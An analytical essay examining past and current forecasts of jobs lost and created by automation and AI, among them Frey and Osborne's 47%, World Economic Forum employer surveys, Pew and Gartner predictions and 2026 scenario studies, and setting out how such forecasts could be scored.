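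Later versions replaced the ten jobs with a percentage. In 2016 the World Economic Forum wrote that, by "one popular estimate", 65% of children then entering primary school would end up in kinds of work that did not yet exist. Doxtdator found that the Forum cited the "Shift Happens" videos, which made a claim about ten jobs, not a percentage of children. Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor of California, had already repeated the figure in 2013, taking it from *Now You See It*, a 2011 book by the American scholar Cathy Davidson.

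Davidson writes in *65% of Future Jobs Haven't Been Invented Yet?* that she first read the 65% figure in a 2007 book by the futurist Jim Carroll. She followed his reference to an Australian website, which gave the figure with some categories of new jobs. After her own book came out, she tried and failed to reach the people behind the study. The website was gone, and a new government had closed the Australian innovation council. She stopped using the figure in about 2012. The example she had taken from the site, genetic counselling, was not a new job, as an American college had been training genetic counsellors since 1969.

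Nobody can check the 65% figure, because it has no published method and no rule for what counts as a new job, and a child who was five in 2016 may still be working in the 2070s. It is also unclear whether "will do" means holding a new kind of job at some point in life or on any given day, and the first would include far more people.

The BBC asked Davidson about the figure in 2017. Its researchers had compared past and present job titles and estimated that perhaps a third of jobs were new. That estimate is close to the imputed share for titles introduced since 1970, which is nearly twice the direct count.

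Davidson thinks job titles are the wrong thing to count. A New York taxi driver who now drives for Uber has the same title but no fixed hours or benefits, and a college professor is much more likely to lack job security than a generation ago. She guesses that close to 100% of jobs have changed in some way, though she says this is only intuition. She is probably right, but her guess can't be scored either, because almost any change would count.

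## Exposure scores, employer surveys and expert polls

Nobody can trace the claim that 65% of children will do jobs that don't exist yet to a published method. The best-known figures about automation since 2013 have clearer origins, since they come from researchers' ratings of what machines could do, employers' descriptions of their staffing plans, or polls of experts. People have quoted them as forecasts of jobs lost or gained, though some were never meant as forecasts and others are hard to check.

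### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

An exposure score rates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or assist with. Frey and Osborne (2013) produced the most quoted one in *The Future of Employment*, estimating that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation by computer-controlled equipment.

Frey and Osborne started with O\*NET's descriptions of 702 occupations. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they were most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then picked nine O\*NET ratings for things machines did badly. Three concerned physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped spaces), two creativity (originality and fine arts), and four dealing with people (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).

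A statistical model learned how the 70 labels varied with the nine ratings. It gave every occupation a number, f, and converted it into a probability:

probability of automation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−f)

Frey and Osborne's model gave each occupation a score, f, and converted it into a probability of automation. An f of 0 gives 50%, and an f of 0.85 gives 70%. They classed occupations above 70% as high risk and those below 30% as low risk. The high-risk occupations had 47% of employment, or about 65 million of the 138 million jobs covered.

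The researchers tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, the model ranked the first as more automatable about nine times in ten. The model was scored against the researchers' own labels, so the test shows that their judgements were consistent but not whether they were correct.

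The 47% also differs from the model's expected share of jobs that machines could do, which is the average of the probabilities, weighted by employment. That average could be anywhere from 39% to 70%, depending on where occupations fall within each published group.

### Why 47% is not a forecast of job losses

Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer buys a machine. Their time span was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also ignored partial automation. If software did half of a clerk's tasks and an employer then needed half as many clerks, their definition would not count those losses. Their 47% figure is therefore not an upper limit.

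Readers who took the paper for a forecast had some reason to. It describes a first wave in which most transport and office support workers are "likely to be substituted by computer capital", and it suggests reading the probabilities as a rough timeline.

Frey and Osborne's estimate doesn't include job creation, because it covers only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010. It also excludes the residual "All Other" occupations, which had 4.6 million jobs, because O\*NET doesn't describe them. New work might appear in these categories, since officials often use them for people whose work has no code of its own. "Computer occupations, all other" grew from about 209,000 jobs to 413,000 between 2008 and 2018, though some of that growth may reflect changes in what the category covered.

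Exposure scores also go out of date. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to stay safe from automation for decades, partly because programs of the time could not hold a convincing conversation. Programs can now converse, write and draw, so experts would probably label the same 70 occupations differently today. The exposure categories that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2026 have the same weakness.

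### The task-based estimate

Bookkeeping clerks scored 98% for automation risk and retail salespeople 92%. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that people in the same occupation do different tasks. Only 24% of the bookkeeping clerks and 4% of the salespeople had jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

They used an international survey of adult skills in which workers reported their own tasks. The survey gave only broad occupation codes, so each American worker could match several of Frey and Osborne's scores. They estimated how the scores varied with tasks, education and other characteristics, gave more weight to the scores that best fitted each worker, and repeated the two steps until the weights settled. This produced a score for each person instead of each occupation. In the United States, 9% of workers scored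 above 70%. The average share across 21 rich countries was also 9%, with national shares ranging from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

The gap was even larger in Germany, where a study that applied the American occupation scores directly had put 59% of jobs at risk.

Arntz and colleagues were right that jobs vary within an occupation, but this is probably not the only reason for their lower figure. A regression can explain only part of the differences between scores, so its predictions bunch towards the middle. Suppose half of a group of workers scores 95% and the other half 15%. If their reported tasks explain only some of that difference, the predictions might be 65% and 45%. The average stays at 55%, but the share above the 70% cut-off falls from half to none. Much of the gap between 47% and 9% may therefore come from applying a cut-off to more tightly bunched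 scores.

The 9% is also based on the same 70 labels, so any mistakes in them carry over. According to the research blog beSpacific, a later OECD working paper put 14% of jobs in 32 countries above the 70% line and another 32% between 50% and 70%. Lowering the line to 50% would therefore more than triple the share, from 14% to 46%.

Arntz and colleagues gave three reasons why even their own figure was not a forecast of job losses. Firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology creates jobs by raising demand. They did not estimate the size of that last effect, so their lower estimate, like the higher one, does not measure new work.

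### What happened to occupations thought to be at risk

In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a study of 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had cited as examples of vulnerable jobs. It separated occupations that earlier computers had barely affected, such as cleaners, truck drivers and fast-food workers, from those that older software was already affecting, such as cashiers, programmers and telemarketers.

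| Employment growth, 2008–18 | Projected in 2008 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 occupations little affected by earlier computers | +8.7% | +13.9% |
| 17 occupations already affected | +7.1% | +2.7% |
| All 27 | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All occupations in the economy | +10.1% | +6.6% |

As a group, the occupations that were supposed to be disappearing grew slightly faster than the economy. The Bureau's projection for the group looks very accurate because large errors for individual occupations cancelled out. The Bureau expected the number of telemarketers to fall by 11%, and it fell by 51%. The number of programmers fell by 41%, against a projected 3%, and the number of journalists by 28%, against a projected 6%. But the number of interpreters and translators rose by 49%, more than twice the projected rate, despite rapid progress in machine translation. The number of labourers who move freight and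 stock by hand rose by 27%, though the Bureau had expected a slight fall.

Automation was not always the cause of the declines. The Bureau attributed most of the fall in telemarketing jobs to caller ID and do-not-call registries, and much of the fall in programming jobs to employers moving the work abroad.

The study also examined the popular reading of the 47%, in which nearly half of all jobs disappear in twenty years. That would require employment to fall by roughly a quarter each decade. Occupations that shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018 held only 9% of jobs in 1999. Occupations that lost more than 5% of their jobs over the period lost 8.5 million in total, from all causes, while the others gained more than 28 million.

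This is good evidence against the popular reading, but less clearly evidence against Frey and Osborne, who had not forecast job losses. Writers had picked the 27 occupations as examples, so the study didn't test whether occupations with higher scores grew more slowly. The data end in 2018, before employers could use the language models that now do some of the work of translators and customer service staff.

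The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, quotes a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago report which found that between 2019 and 2024 exposure to AI did "not map mechanically onto job loss, at least in the short run". It also quotes the investment company Vanguard, which found that jobs and pay grew faster in the roughly 100 most exposed occupations than in others. Both results would make sense if exposure measures augmentation, which pushes employment up, as well as automation, which pushes it down. But they cover only a few years, and the institute chose them to support its case that fears of AI are overblown.

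### How employers' plans became 133 million jobs

Exposure scores leave out job creation, so people who want a figure for it have often turned to the World Economic Forum, which asks large employers every two or three years how they expect their workforces to change. In *Machines will do more tasks than humans by 2025* (2018), it forecast that the world would gain 133 million new jobs and lose 75 million by 2022.

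The survey behind these figures covered 313 companies with more than 15 million employees in total, according to the Local Job Network, a recruitment site. Most were multinationals or large domestic firms. Together, the companies expected to cut 0.98 million jobs and add 1.74 million. The Forum extrapolated these numbers to all employees of large firms outside farming and presented the result as one set of estimates among several.

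The global figures of 133 million and 75 million are each about 76 times the survey figures of 1.74 million and 0.98 million. Each job in a surveyed company's plans therefore stood for about 76 jobs worldwide. If one company cancelled plans for 10,000 new posts, the global forecast would fall by roughly 760,000.

The scaling assumes that firms outside the survey would behave like those in it. That is doubtful, since companies that answer a World Economic Forum survey may be unusually keen on new technology. The survey also can't include companies founded during the forecast period, where some of the new kinds of work may appear.

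A "new job" in these figures is an additional job, whether or not the occupation is new. The growing roles for 2022 included data analysts and software developers, according to the World Economic Forum's *5 things to know about the future of jobs* (2018). By the 2025 edition they included delivery drivers and farmworkers. An extra fruit picker counts the same as someone hired for a job nobody has done before. The figures are gross gains across all occupations, so nobody can work out from them how much of the work is new.

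### Checking the Forum's figures

No statistical office counts the jobs that machines create or remove worldwide, so nobody can directly check the forecasts of 133 million jobs created and 75 million removed. World employment rose between 2018 and 2022, but the working-age population also grew and a pandemic intervened, so the employment totals can't show whether the forecast net gain of 58 million was roughly right or badly wrong.

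Some of the Forum's other forecasts are easier to check. In 2018 employers estimated that machines accounted for 29% of the hours spent on workplace tasks, and expected 42% by 2022 and more than half by 2025. In the 2023 edition they estimated 34%, a rise of five percentage points in about five years, when they had expected thirteen in four. The two surveys did not cover the same companies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that managers overestimated how fast they would automate.

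Another forecast became impossible to check within two years. In its 2018 Future of Jobs Report, the World Economic Forum expected emerging occupations to rise from 16% to 27% of large firms' staff by 2022. The 2020 edition put their share at 7.8%. It is very unlikely that half of these jobs had disappeared, so the list of occupations or the mix of companies must have changed.

The headline figures have moved a great deal from one edition to the next:

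| Edition | Forecast period ends | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 2 million | 7 million | −5 million |
| 2018 | 2022 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2025 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |

The editions cover different countries and numbers of workers, so shares of employment are a fairer comparison. In the 2023 edition, which covered 673 million jobs, employers expected to add jobs equal to 10% of that total and cut 12%. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) put the 170 million new jobs at 14% of current formal employment and the 92 million displaced jobs at 8%. In two years, the forecast went from a net loss of 2% to a net gain of 7%. It seems unlikely that the prospects for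 work improved that much, and the change more likely reflects employers' mood at the time and which employers responded.

The method changed too. For 2025 the World Economic Forum combined employers' expectations with employment data from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. As the Forum explains in its introduction, it also counted the effects of five broad trends, including ageing populations, the move to cleaner energy and trade conflict. The 2018 figures were about the division of work between people and machines, so the rise from 133 million to 170 million doesn't show that employers now expect automation to create more jobs than before.

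### The experts Pew asked in 2014

For *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), the Pew Research Center and Elon University invited more than 12,000 people who followed technology to answer questions online between November 2013 and January 2014. One question was whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 who answered, 48% expected this and 52% did not.

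Pew called this a canvassing because the respondents had chosen to take part and did not represent experts as a whole. Pew found many of them through mailing lists for internet analysts, and some were interested members of the public. A third of respondents gave their main area of interest as "other". They probably knew more about technology than about labour markets, which may be why they largely agreed on what machines would do but split almost evenly on jobs.

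About 84% of the respondents said they were based in North America, so American figures are a reasonable test of their forecasts. US employment rose from about 146 million in 2014 to more than 163 million in 2025. Unemployment fell from 6.2% to a little over 4%, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from about 77% to more than 80%. Some pessimists had wrongly expected masses of unemployable people and a breakdown of social order.

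The question is harder to score because it was about jobs that AI and robots created or displaced, and employment figures don't separate jobs by cause. If these machines had removed 5 million jobs and created 3 million, the pessimists would have been right, even though employment grew by 17 million for other reasons. It is reasonable to side with the majority, because there is no sign of large net losses from these machines by 2025, but nobody can prove that the majority was right.

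Even if there was no net job loss, the Pew poll did only slightly better than a coin toss as a forecast. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Treating the 48% as a probability of net job loss gives 0.48² = 0.23, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. But the 48% isn't really a probability, since Pew asked for a yes or a no and didn't ask how sure anyone was.

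The written comments contain better forecasts than the totals. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors, thought self-driving cars very likely by 2025 and expected Google search to become more like a dialogue. By then, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities and Google was answering searches conversationally. Stowe Boyd, a technology researcher, wrongly predicted that by 2025 teenagers would no longer deliver pizzas and people would look at X-rays only when machines disagreed.

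Pew did not ask anyone to name new occupations. The journalist John Markoff declined to choose between the two answers because he found the question too hard. He asked who would have thought, fifteen years earlier, that search engine optimisation would become a significant job category. A few optimists gave examples of new work, such as managing companies' social media, but these jobs already existed in 2014. The majority were confident mostly because new jobs had appeared in the past.

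### Gartner's one job in three

Gartner, a technology research company, made a much bolder forecast. At its Florida conference in October 2014, its head of research, Peter Sondergaard, said that software and robots would replace one job in three by 2025 (Barajas, 2014, *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*). Later accounts, including the R Street Institute's, often date the forecast to 2015. A 2015 version exists, but Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015) gives it as a third of existing knowledge workers' jobs, a narrower claim.

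Both versions failed in the United States. If a third of the country's 2014 jobs, about 49 million, had disappeared, other parts of the economy would have had to add about 66 million jobs in eleven years for employment to still reach 163 million. That is more than total employment grew between 1969 and 2000.

Gartner forecast a gross loss of jobs, which new jobs could offset, so growth in total employment isn't quite enough to refute it. In the Bureau's 2014–24 evaluation, however, a model that assumed no change in the mix of occupations put only about 10.6% of jobs in the wrong occupation. If machines had taken a third of all jobs, the mix should have changed far more, unless they had taken about the same proportion from every occupation. The forecast did no better on knowledge work, since managers and professionals rose from about 38% of employed Americans in 2014 to more than 42% a decade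 later.

In its own announcement from the conference, Gartner (2014) did address job creation, forecasting that by 2018 digital businesses would need 50% fewer "business process workers" and that there would be a 500% increase in "digital jobs". Nobody can score these forecasts because they include no definition or starting number for either group. Gartner also expected a surge in specialised jobs over the next seven years, led by integration specialists, digital business architects, regulatory analysts and risk professionals. Companies already employed people in most of these roles, so Gartner's list, like earlier ones, mainly predicted growth in existing jobs.

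By December 2017 Gartner had become optimistic, forecasting that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 and eliminate 1.8 million. No change in employment over the previous three years could explain such a large shift in its outlook.

### Forecasts with a number and a date

Some individual experts have made claims that are much easier to score. In 2016 the management scholar Ethan Mollick bet the economist Rob Seamans that robots would take half the jobs in American warehousing within ten years, which would have left about 450,000 jobs. The R Street Institute reports that the industry now employs about 1.8 million people. Mollick was badly wrong, but his bet is easy to score because it named an industry, a number and a date. Warehouses did buy many robots, but Mollick would also have needed to forecast online shopping, which grew faster than the robots saved labour.

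In the same year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better than they could. Like most earlier pessimists, he was more accurate about the technology than about its effect on jobs. Software did match radiologists in many published tests, but the number of American radiologists treating patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and they are still in great demand. The profession grew a little more slowly than medicine as a whole, so its share of all doctors had slipped from 4.35% to 4.26% by 2019.

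| Method | What goes in | What comes out | New work | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation scores (Frey and Osborne) | Experts' labels for 70 occupations and ratings of 702 | Share of 2010 jobs in occupations that machines could probably do | Left out | Not as job losses, but the ranking can be compared with later growth |
| Task-based scores (Arntz and colleagues) | The same scores and workers' reports of their tasks | Share of workers whose own jobs are highly automatable | Left out | Same as above |
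| Employer survey (World Economic Forum) | Large firms' staffing plans, scaled up | Jobs created and displaced worldwide | Mixed with growth in old occupations | Not the headline totals; some smaller forecasts, such as the share of tasks machines do |
| Expert poll (Pew Research Center) | Yes-or-no opinions | Share of respondents expecting a net loss | Only in comments | Loosely, against total employment |
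| Company forecast (Gartner) | Analysts' judgement | A share of jobs lost by a given year | A few job names | Yes for the one-in-three forecast, which failed |

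## What the record implies for forecasts about AI

Optimists about AI often argue from history. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. New work appeared after earlier waves of automation.
2. Forecasters did not foresee that work.
3. AI is another case of the same kind.
4. People should therefore expect new work after AI too, even though nobody can name it yet.

### New work appeared, but automation was not the source

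New work certainly appeared, but *New Frontiers* found that new job titles were associated with augmentation and rising demand, not with automation. A forecast that AI will create new jobs must therefore assume that AI will augment work or raise demand as well as take over tasks. A program that answers the same customer complaints with fewer staff probably won't do either, but one that lets a village clinic offer a service only large hospitals could offer before might.

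New work may also not have kept up with automation recently. Labour's share of American income fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the task model, a falling share can mean that automation is taking over tasks faster than new ones appear. The decline began more than twenty years ago, though, so AI can't have caused most of it.

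### What the forecasters' failure proves

Forecasters missed most new work, apart from jobs like programmer that already existed on a small scale. This supports the optimists less than they tend to think, although it does rebut pessimists who take our inability to name the new jobs as proof that there won't be any.

Suppose that forecasters fail to name new jobs 90% of the time when many are coming, and every time when none are. Someone who starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely, and then sees forecasters fail, should lower the probability of many new jobs from 50% to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or 47%. The failure is therefore very weak evidence against new jobs. It isn't evidence for them either, so optimists need other evidence.

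### How many past cases there are

Optimists base their forecasts about AI on a reference class, the set of past cases from which one infers the likely outcome of a new case. The census index covers eight decades and thousands of titles, but by a generous count it might include only three independent waves of automation: the mechanisation of farms, the automation of factories, and the computer.

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success, after n successes and no failures, at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 80% after three cases. Applying that figure to AI assumes that AI belongs in the same class as those three cases. Someone who thinks that assumption is 50% likely to be true, and who would otherwise put the chance of success at 50%, gets 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%, or 65%.

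All the dated titles are also American. The US population grew throughout the period, and women were entering paid work in large numbers.

### If AI does the new tasks too

The most serious reason to treat AI differently from past automation is that it may do the new tasks along with the old ones. Autor and colleagues describe a version of this argument by the economist Daniel Susskind, in which machines take over an ever larger set of tasks until labour's share of income approaches zero. Leontief reached a similar conclusion by comparing workers with horses.

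People might still find work in such an economy, but they would have to match the machine's price. If an AI system can write a report for $5 and a person needs five hours, nobody will pay that person more than $1 an hour. The machine's price keeps falling, so the wage could fall below what a person needs to live on.

One reply is that jobs contain tasks AI can't do. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises an essay by Peter McCrory, head of economic research at the AI company Anthropic. McCrory found no occupation in O\*NET for which people used Anthropic's model, Claude, to complete every task. The remaining tasks, such as dealing with people face to face, limit how much AI can speed up the whole job, and they make people who are good at them more valuable. He also argues that more complex AI output has so far required more expert users.

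Autor and colleagues argue that new work pays because it needs expertise that few people have yet. This explains the past well, but whether it carries over to AI depends on how long people take to learn a new skill compared with how long AI takes, which the census index doesn't measure. McCrory's evidence is about the AI systems of 2026, and McCrory limited the judgement to 12 months.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, show how much depends on this point. They built a task model of the US economy up to 2030, with three scenarios. In each one, they set the number of new tasks for people per automated task, which they call the reinstatement ratio. To a first approximation:

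net loss of tasks done by people = (1 − reinstatement ratio) × tasks automated

The tasks automated are the product of three other assumptions. The last three rows of the table follow from the researchers' figures for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
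| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tasks automated | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| New tasks | 1% | 2.25% | 0% |
| Net loss of tasks | 1% | 6.75% | 27% |

Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points in the modest scenario. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) is unemployed. If the extreme scenario used the same ratio of 0.5 as the modest scenario, the net loss of tasks would be 13.5% instead of 27%.

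The ratio of 0.5 comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for past automation, and the other two ratios are assumptions. Korinek and colleagues call the scenarios illustrations, not predictions, and attach no probabilities to them. They also assume that people fill every new task as soon as it appears, which favors new work.

Most people still have jobs even in the extreme scenario. Wages outside the cognitive occupations end up 34% higher than they would be without AI, because demand rises for work that AI doesn't do. But the researchers left out rapid progress in robotics, and the higher demand for this work depends partly on that omission.

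### A test of speed

New work could appear after AI, as it did after earlier automation, but too slowly to replace the jobs lost. Lin estimated the share of workers in job titles that had appeared over the previous 10 to 15 years, which gives a rough idea of the past pace. Dividing each share by the number of years and multiplying by five gives a five-year rate to compare with a five-year forecast of displacement.

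The test below uses a loss of 10% of existing jobs in five years. The last column uses a published forecast from the research and consulting company Forrester, whose *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* puts the loss at 6.1%, or 10.4 million jobs.

| Source of the past pace | Workers in new titles | Years covered | New work per five years | Gap if 10% of jobs go | Gap if 6.1% go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
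| Lin, 1980 | 8.5% | 15 | 2.8% | 7.2% | 3.3% |
| Lin, 1990 | 8.2% | 13 | 3.2% | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| Lin, 2000 | 4.4% | 10 | 2.2% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Direct count, 1950 | 7.2% | 20 | 1.8% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Direct count, 2011–2023 | 18.3% | about 50 | 1.8% | 8.2% | 4.3% |

In an economy with 170 million jobs, a 10% loss is 17 million. At its past rate, new work would absorb about 3 to 5 million people, so existing occupations would have to add 12 to 14 million jobs just to keep employment level. To offset the whole loss by itself, new work would have to form three to five and a half times as fast.

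The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- New work forms at a steady pace. Some titles grow quickly and then fade, so any particular five years could be well above or below the average.
- AI does not change that pace, which is the most doubtful assumption.
- The 10% covers all losses of old jobs. Losses from other causes would widen the gap.
- Displaced workers can do the new jobs. In the past, new work has gone more often to younger and more educated people.
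- The number of people who want work stays the same. BLS projects employment growth of 3.5% over ten years, so about 3 million more people would need jobs within five.

Old occupations might be able to add that many jobs, since American employment grew by 12% between 1964 and 1969, when demand was strong. But many of the people who took those jobs were young or were homemakers entering paid work, and a displaced accountant can't become an electrician as easily. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in normal times only about one in seven people who find a job move between cognitive and other occupations.

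Nobody knows how much AI could speed up the creation of new work. The best-documented acceleration, in counties with wartime factories, added only 0.35 percentage points to the share of new work by 1950.

The same kind of arithmetic counts against the displacement forecast. Between 1999 and 2018, occupations that shrank lost about 1.7% of all jobs every five years, so a 10% loss over the same span would be about six times as fast. This comparison leaves out jobs lost within occupations that grew overall, but the difference is still large. A forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to fall by half after 2010, even though their work was already obsolete. Others on the site expect AI to spread faster than any earlier technology. If they are right, past job losses are as poor a guide as past job gains.

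### Unforeseen jobs as a guarantee

Pessimists usually go wrong by leaving out new work, which amounts to forecasting that there will be none. Some optimists make the opposite mistake and assume that new work will match the job losses, without estimating how much there will be.

An optimist who can't name the future jobs can't know how many there will be, what they will pay or whether displaced workers will get them. The past pace of new kinds of work is a better starting point than assuming that none will appear or that it will replace every job lost. That pace suggests new kinds of work for 2 or 3% of workers over the next five years, though the share could be much higher or lower.

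### New jobs in current forecasts

The best-known warnings come from company leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while the world became much richer. Neither estimated how many jobs AI would create, though Amodei's unemployment figure implies too few to offset the losses.

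Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reports that Amodei gave a similar warning in November 2026 about some entry-level white-collar jobs. If the five years are counted from the date of each warning, the deadline has moved from 2030 to 2031, and a forecast whose deadline moves back every year can never be proven wrong.

McCrory, who works for Amodei, has been much calmer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes McCrory's view that AI had not had a significant impact on the American labour market. Their views don't strictly contradict each other, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was predicting the next few years.

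The most careful survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) for the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a pace of AI progress, then assuming it would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid case, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

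| Economists' median forecast of labour force participation | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything considered | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| If AI progress is rapid | about 59% | 55.0% |

The rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The economists gave the rapid case a 14% chance, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 in the rapid case. The economists' rapid and slow forecasts of labor force participation differ by about 4.2 percentage points, which is about 11 million of 270 million adults, and Karger and colleagues rounded this down. The result is a net figure, so it is compatible with 15 million jobs lost and 5 million created, or with 60 million lost and 50 million created. It also excludes displaced workers who keep searching for a job, because they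 still count as participating in the labor force.

The survey covered only existing occupations. Each respondent ranked ten of 43 occupation groups by expected growth rate. The economists expected gains in personal care and health work and losses among clerks and machine operators.

The experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how capable AI would become. People can therefore agree about the technology and still disagree about jobs, as one would expect from the telephone engineers' record. A large part of the experts' disagreement is over how far the argument from history applies to AI.

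Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part with those of five forecasters selected for their past accuracy. In December 2026 the median forecast was that American employment, compared with 2025, would be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. Metaculus reported that the forecast for 2035 was about 3% lower than 2025 when it launched the hub in the spring, so its forecasters have become gloomier. Only about 27 people had forecast on a typical question, by Metaculus' count.

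One of the five selected forecasters expects new jobs to appear by 2030, as they did after earlier technologies, but expects job losses from AI to outweigh them by 2035. Another predicts that AI will outrun "the pace at which we find new uses of labor", which is almost exactly what Keynes wrote in 1930.

Metaculus compares its forecast with the BLS projection, which it treats as describing a world with little or no AI. The gap by 2035 is about 7.5 percentage points, or roughly 12 million jobs. The comparison is a little unfair to BLS, whose analysts adjust some occupations for AI and assume nearly full employment regardless.

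Most of the job growth in optimistic forecasts is in existing occupations. According to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country*, BLS expects demand for AI to help add 926,700 jobs in professional, scientific and technical services by 2035. The World Economic Forum's forecast of 170 million new jobs by 2030 also includes growth in existing occupations.

The public's forecasts are closer to the middle. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, whether it would replace or assist workers, and how long displaced workers would take to find a job. The median answers matched the substantial scenario. The researchers did not ask how many new tasks AI would create for people.

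### The evidence so far

Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and some secretaries and salespeople had the heaviest losses. Employment of medical secretaries, one of the 18, was growing fast, so employment in the other 17 combined must have fallen by more than 0.2%.

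The gap of one percentage point is about 100,000 jobs, in a country with some 160 million jobs. It covers a single year, and some of these occupations were shrinking before chatbots existed. The figures end in May 2025, so they don't cover the more capable AI systems that companies adopted later.

McCrory's data run to June 2026, when unemployment was 4.2%. Unemployment had not risen faster in the jobs where people use Claude most for automation than in other jobs. Adverts for software jobs had been growing since May 2025, and faster than average.

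Young workers are the main exception. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found a 13% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Karger and colleagues note that a Danish study found a similar fall but no strong link to whether the employer had adopted AI. A review for Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes two more studies that make the effect of AI less clear. One found that job adverts in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The other, using a government household survey, found that unemployment rose less among exposed workers than among others.

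The Brookings review calls the evidence inconclusive, which seems right. It also warns against relying on companies' own reports, since a chief executive would rather blame layoffs on AI than admit they hired too many people.

Low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence about unemployment in 2030, because it fits both the modest scenario and the early part of the extreme one in Korinek and colleagues' work. Their scenarios differ very little until after 2027.

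None of these studies measures new work, because all of them follow occupations that already exist. Some new work may never appear as a new job title. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the scenarios, gives the example of a nurse who starts checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients. That is a new task, but the nurse would probably still write "nurse" on a census form.

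### What a forecaster should state

A forecast about AI and jobs can be scored only if the forecaster commits to certain details in advance:

- **Gross and net change.** The same net change can hide very different amounts of disruption.
- **A date.** A fixed year, not "within five years" in a warning that people keep repeating.
- **A data source.** A named series that someone will still publish in that year, which rules out "jobs created by AI".
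- **A range.** For example, limits that the forecaster thinks have an 80% chance of containing the result.
- **A naive model.** The forecast should beat it.

This invented example covers 2025–2030, and every figure is a percentage of 2025 employment. In the naive model, losses repeat those of 1999–2018, and total growth comes from the BLS projection.

| | Forecast | Naive model | Outcome | Forecast's error | Naive model's error |
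|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost in shrinking occupations | 6.0% | 1.7% | 4.5% | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Jobs gained in growing occupations | 5.5% | 3.4% | 5.7% | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Net change | −0.5% | +1.7% | +1.2% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The naive model predicted the net change in jobs much more accurately than the forecaster did, because it greatly underestimated both losses and gains and the two errors nearly cancelled. The forecaster understood the period better but overestimated the losses. Judging them on net change alone would mislead readers about which to trust next time.

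Ranges matter because a median alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecasters are. In the rapid case for 2050, the economists' combined 80% range for labour force participation ran from about 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce, to about 65%, which is higher than today's rate. The range probably reflects their uncertainty accurately, but it is so wide that almost any outcome would fall inside it.

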